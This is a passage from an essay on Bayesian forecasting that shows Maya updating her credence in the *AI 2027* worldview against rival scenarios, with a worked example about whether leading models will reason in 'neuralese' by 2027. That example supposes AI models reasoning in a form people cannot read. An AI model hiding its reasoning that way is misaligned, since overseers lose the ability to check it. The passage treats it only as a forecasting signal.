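| Steady progress, no explosion | 45% | 0.026 | 62% |
| The sceptic's plateau | 45% | 0.0015 | 4% |

Maya now gives the plateau almost no probability, but she finds steady progress nearly twice as likely as *AI 2027*'s worldview. Adding one more rival lowered her credence in that worldview from 83% to 34%, a larger difference than the one between her answer and Tom's. Readers who vary their inputs should therefore vary the list of rivals before refining probabilities to the second decimal place, which may not be needed at all.

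Maya can do better with the predictions for 2027, because she can still write down her numbers before the outcomes are known. Suppose she thinks the chance that a leading model uses neuralese by the end of that year is 40% under *AI 2027*'s worldview, 20% under steady progress and 5% under the plateau. If one does, her credence in *AI 2027*'s worldview should rise from 34% to 52%. If leading models still reason in text that people can read, it should fall to 28%.
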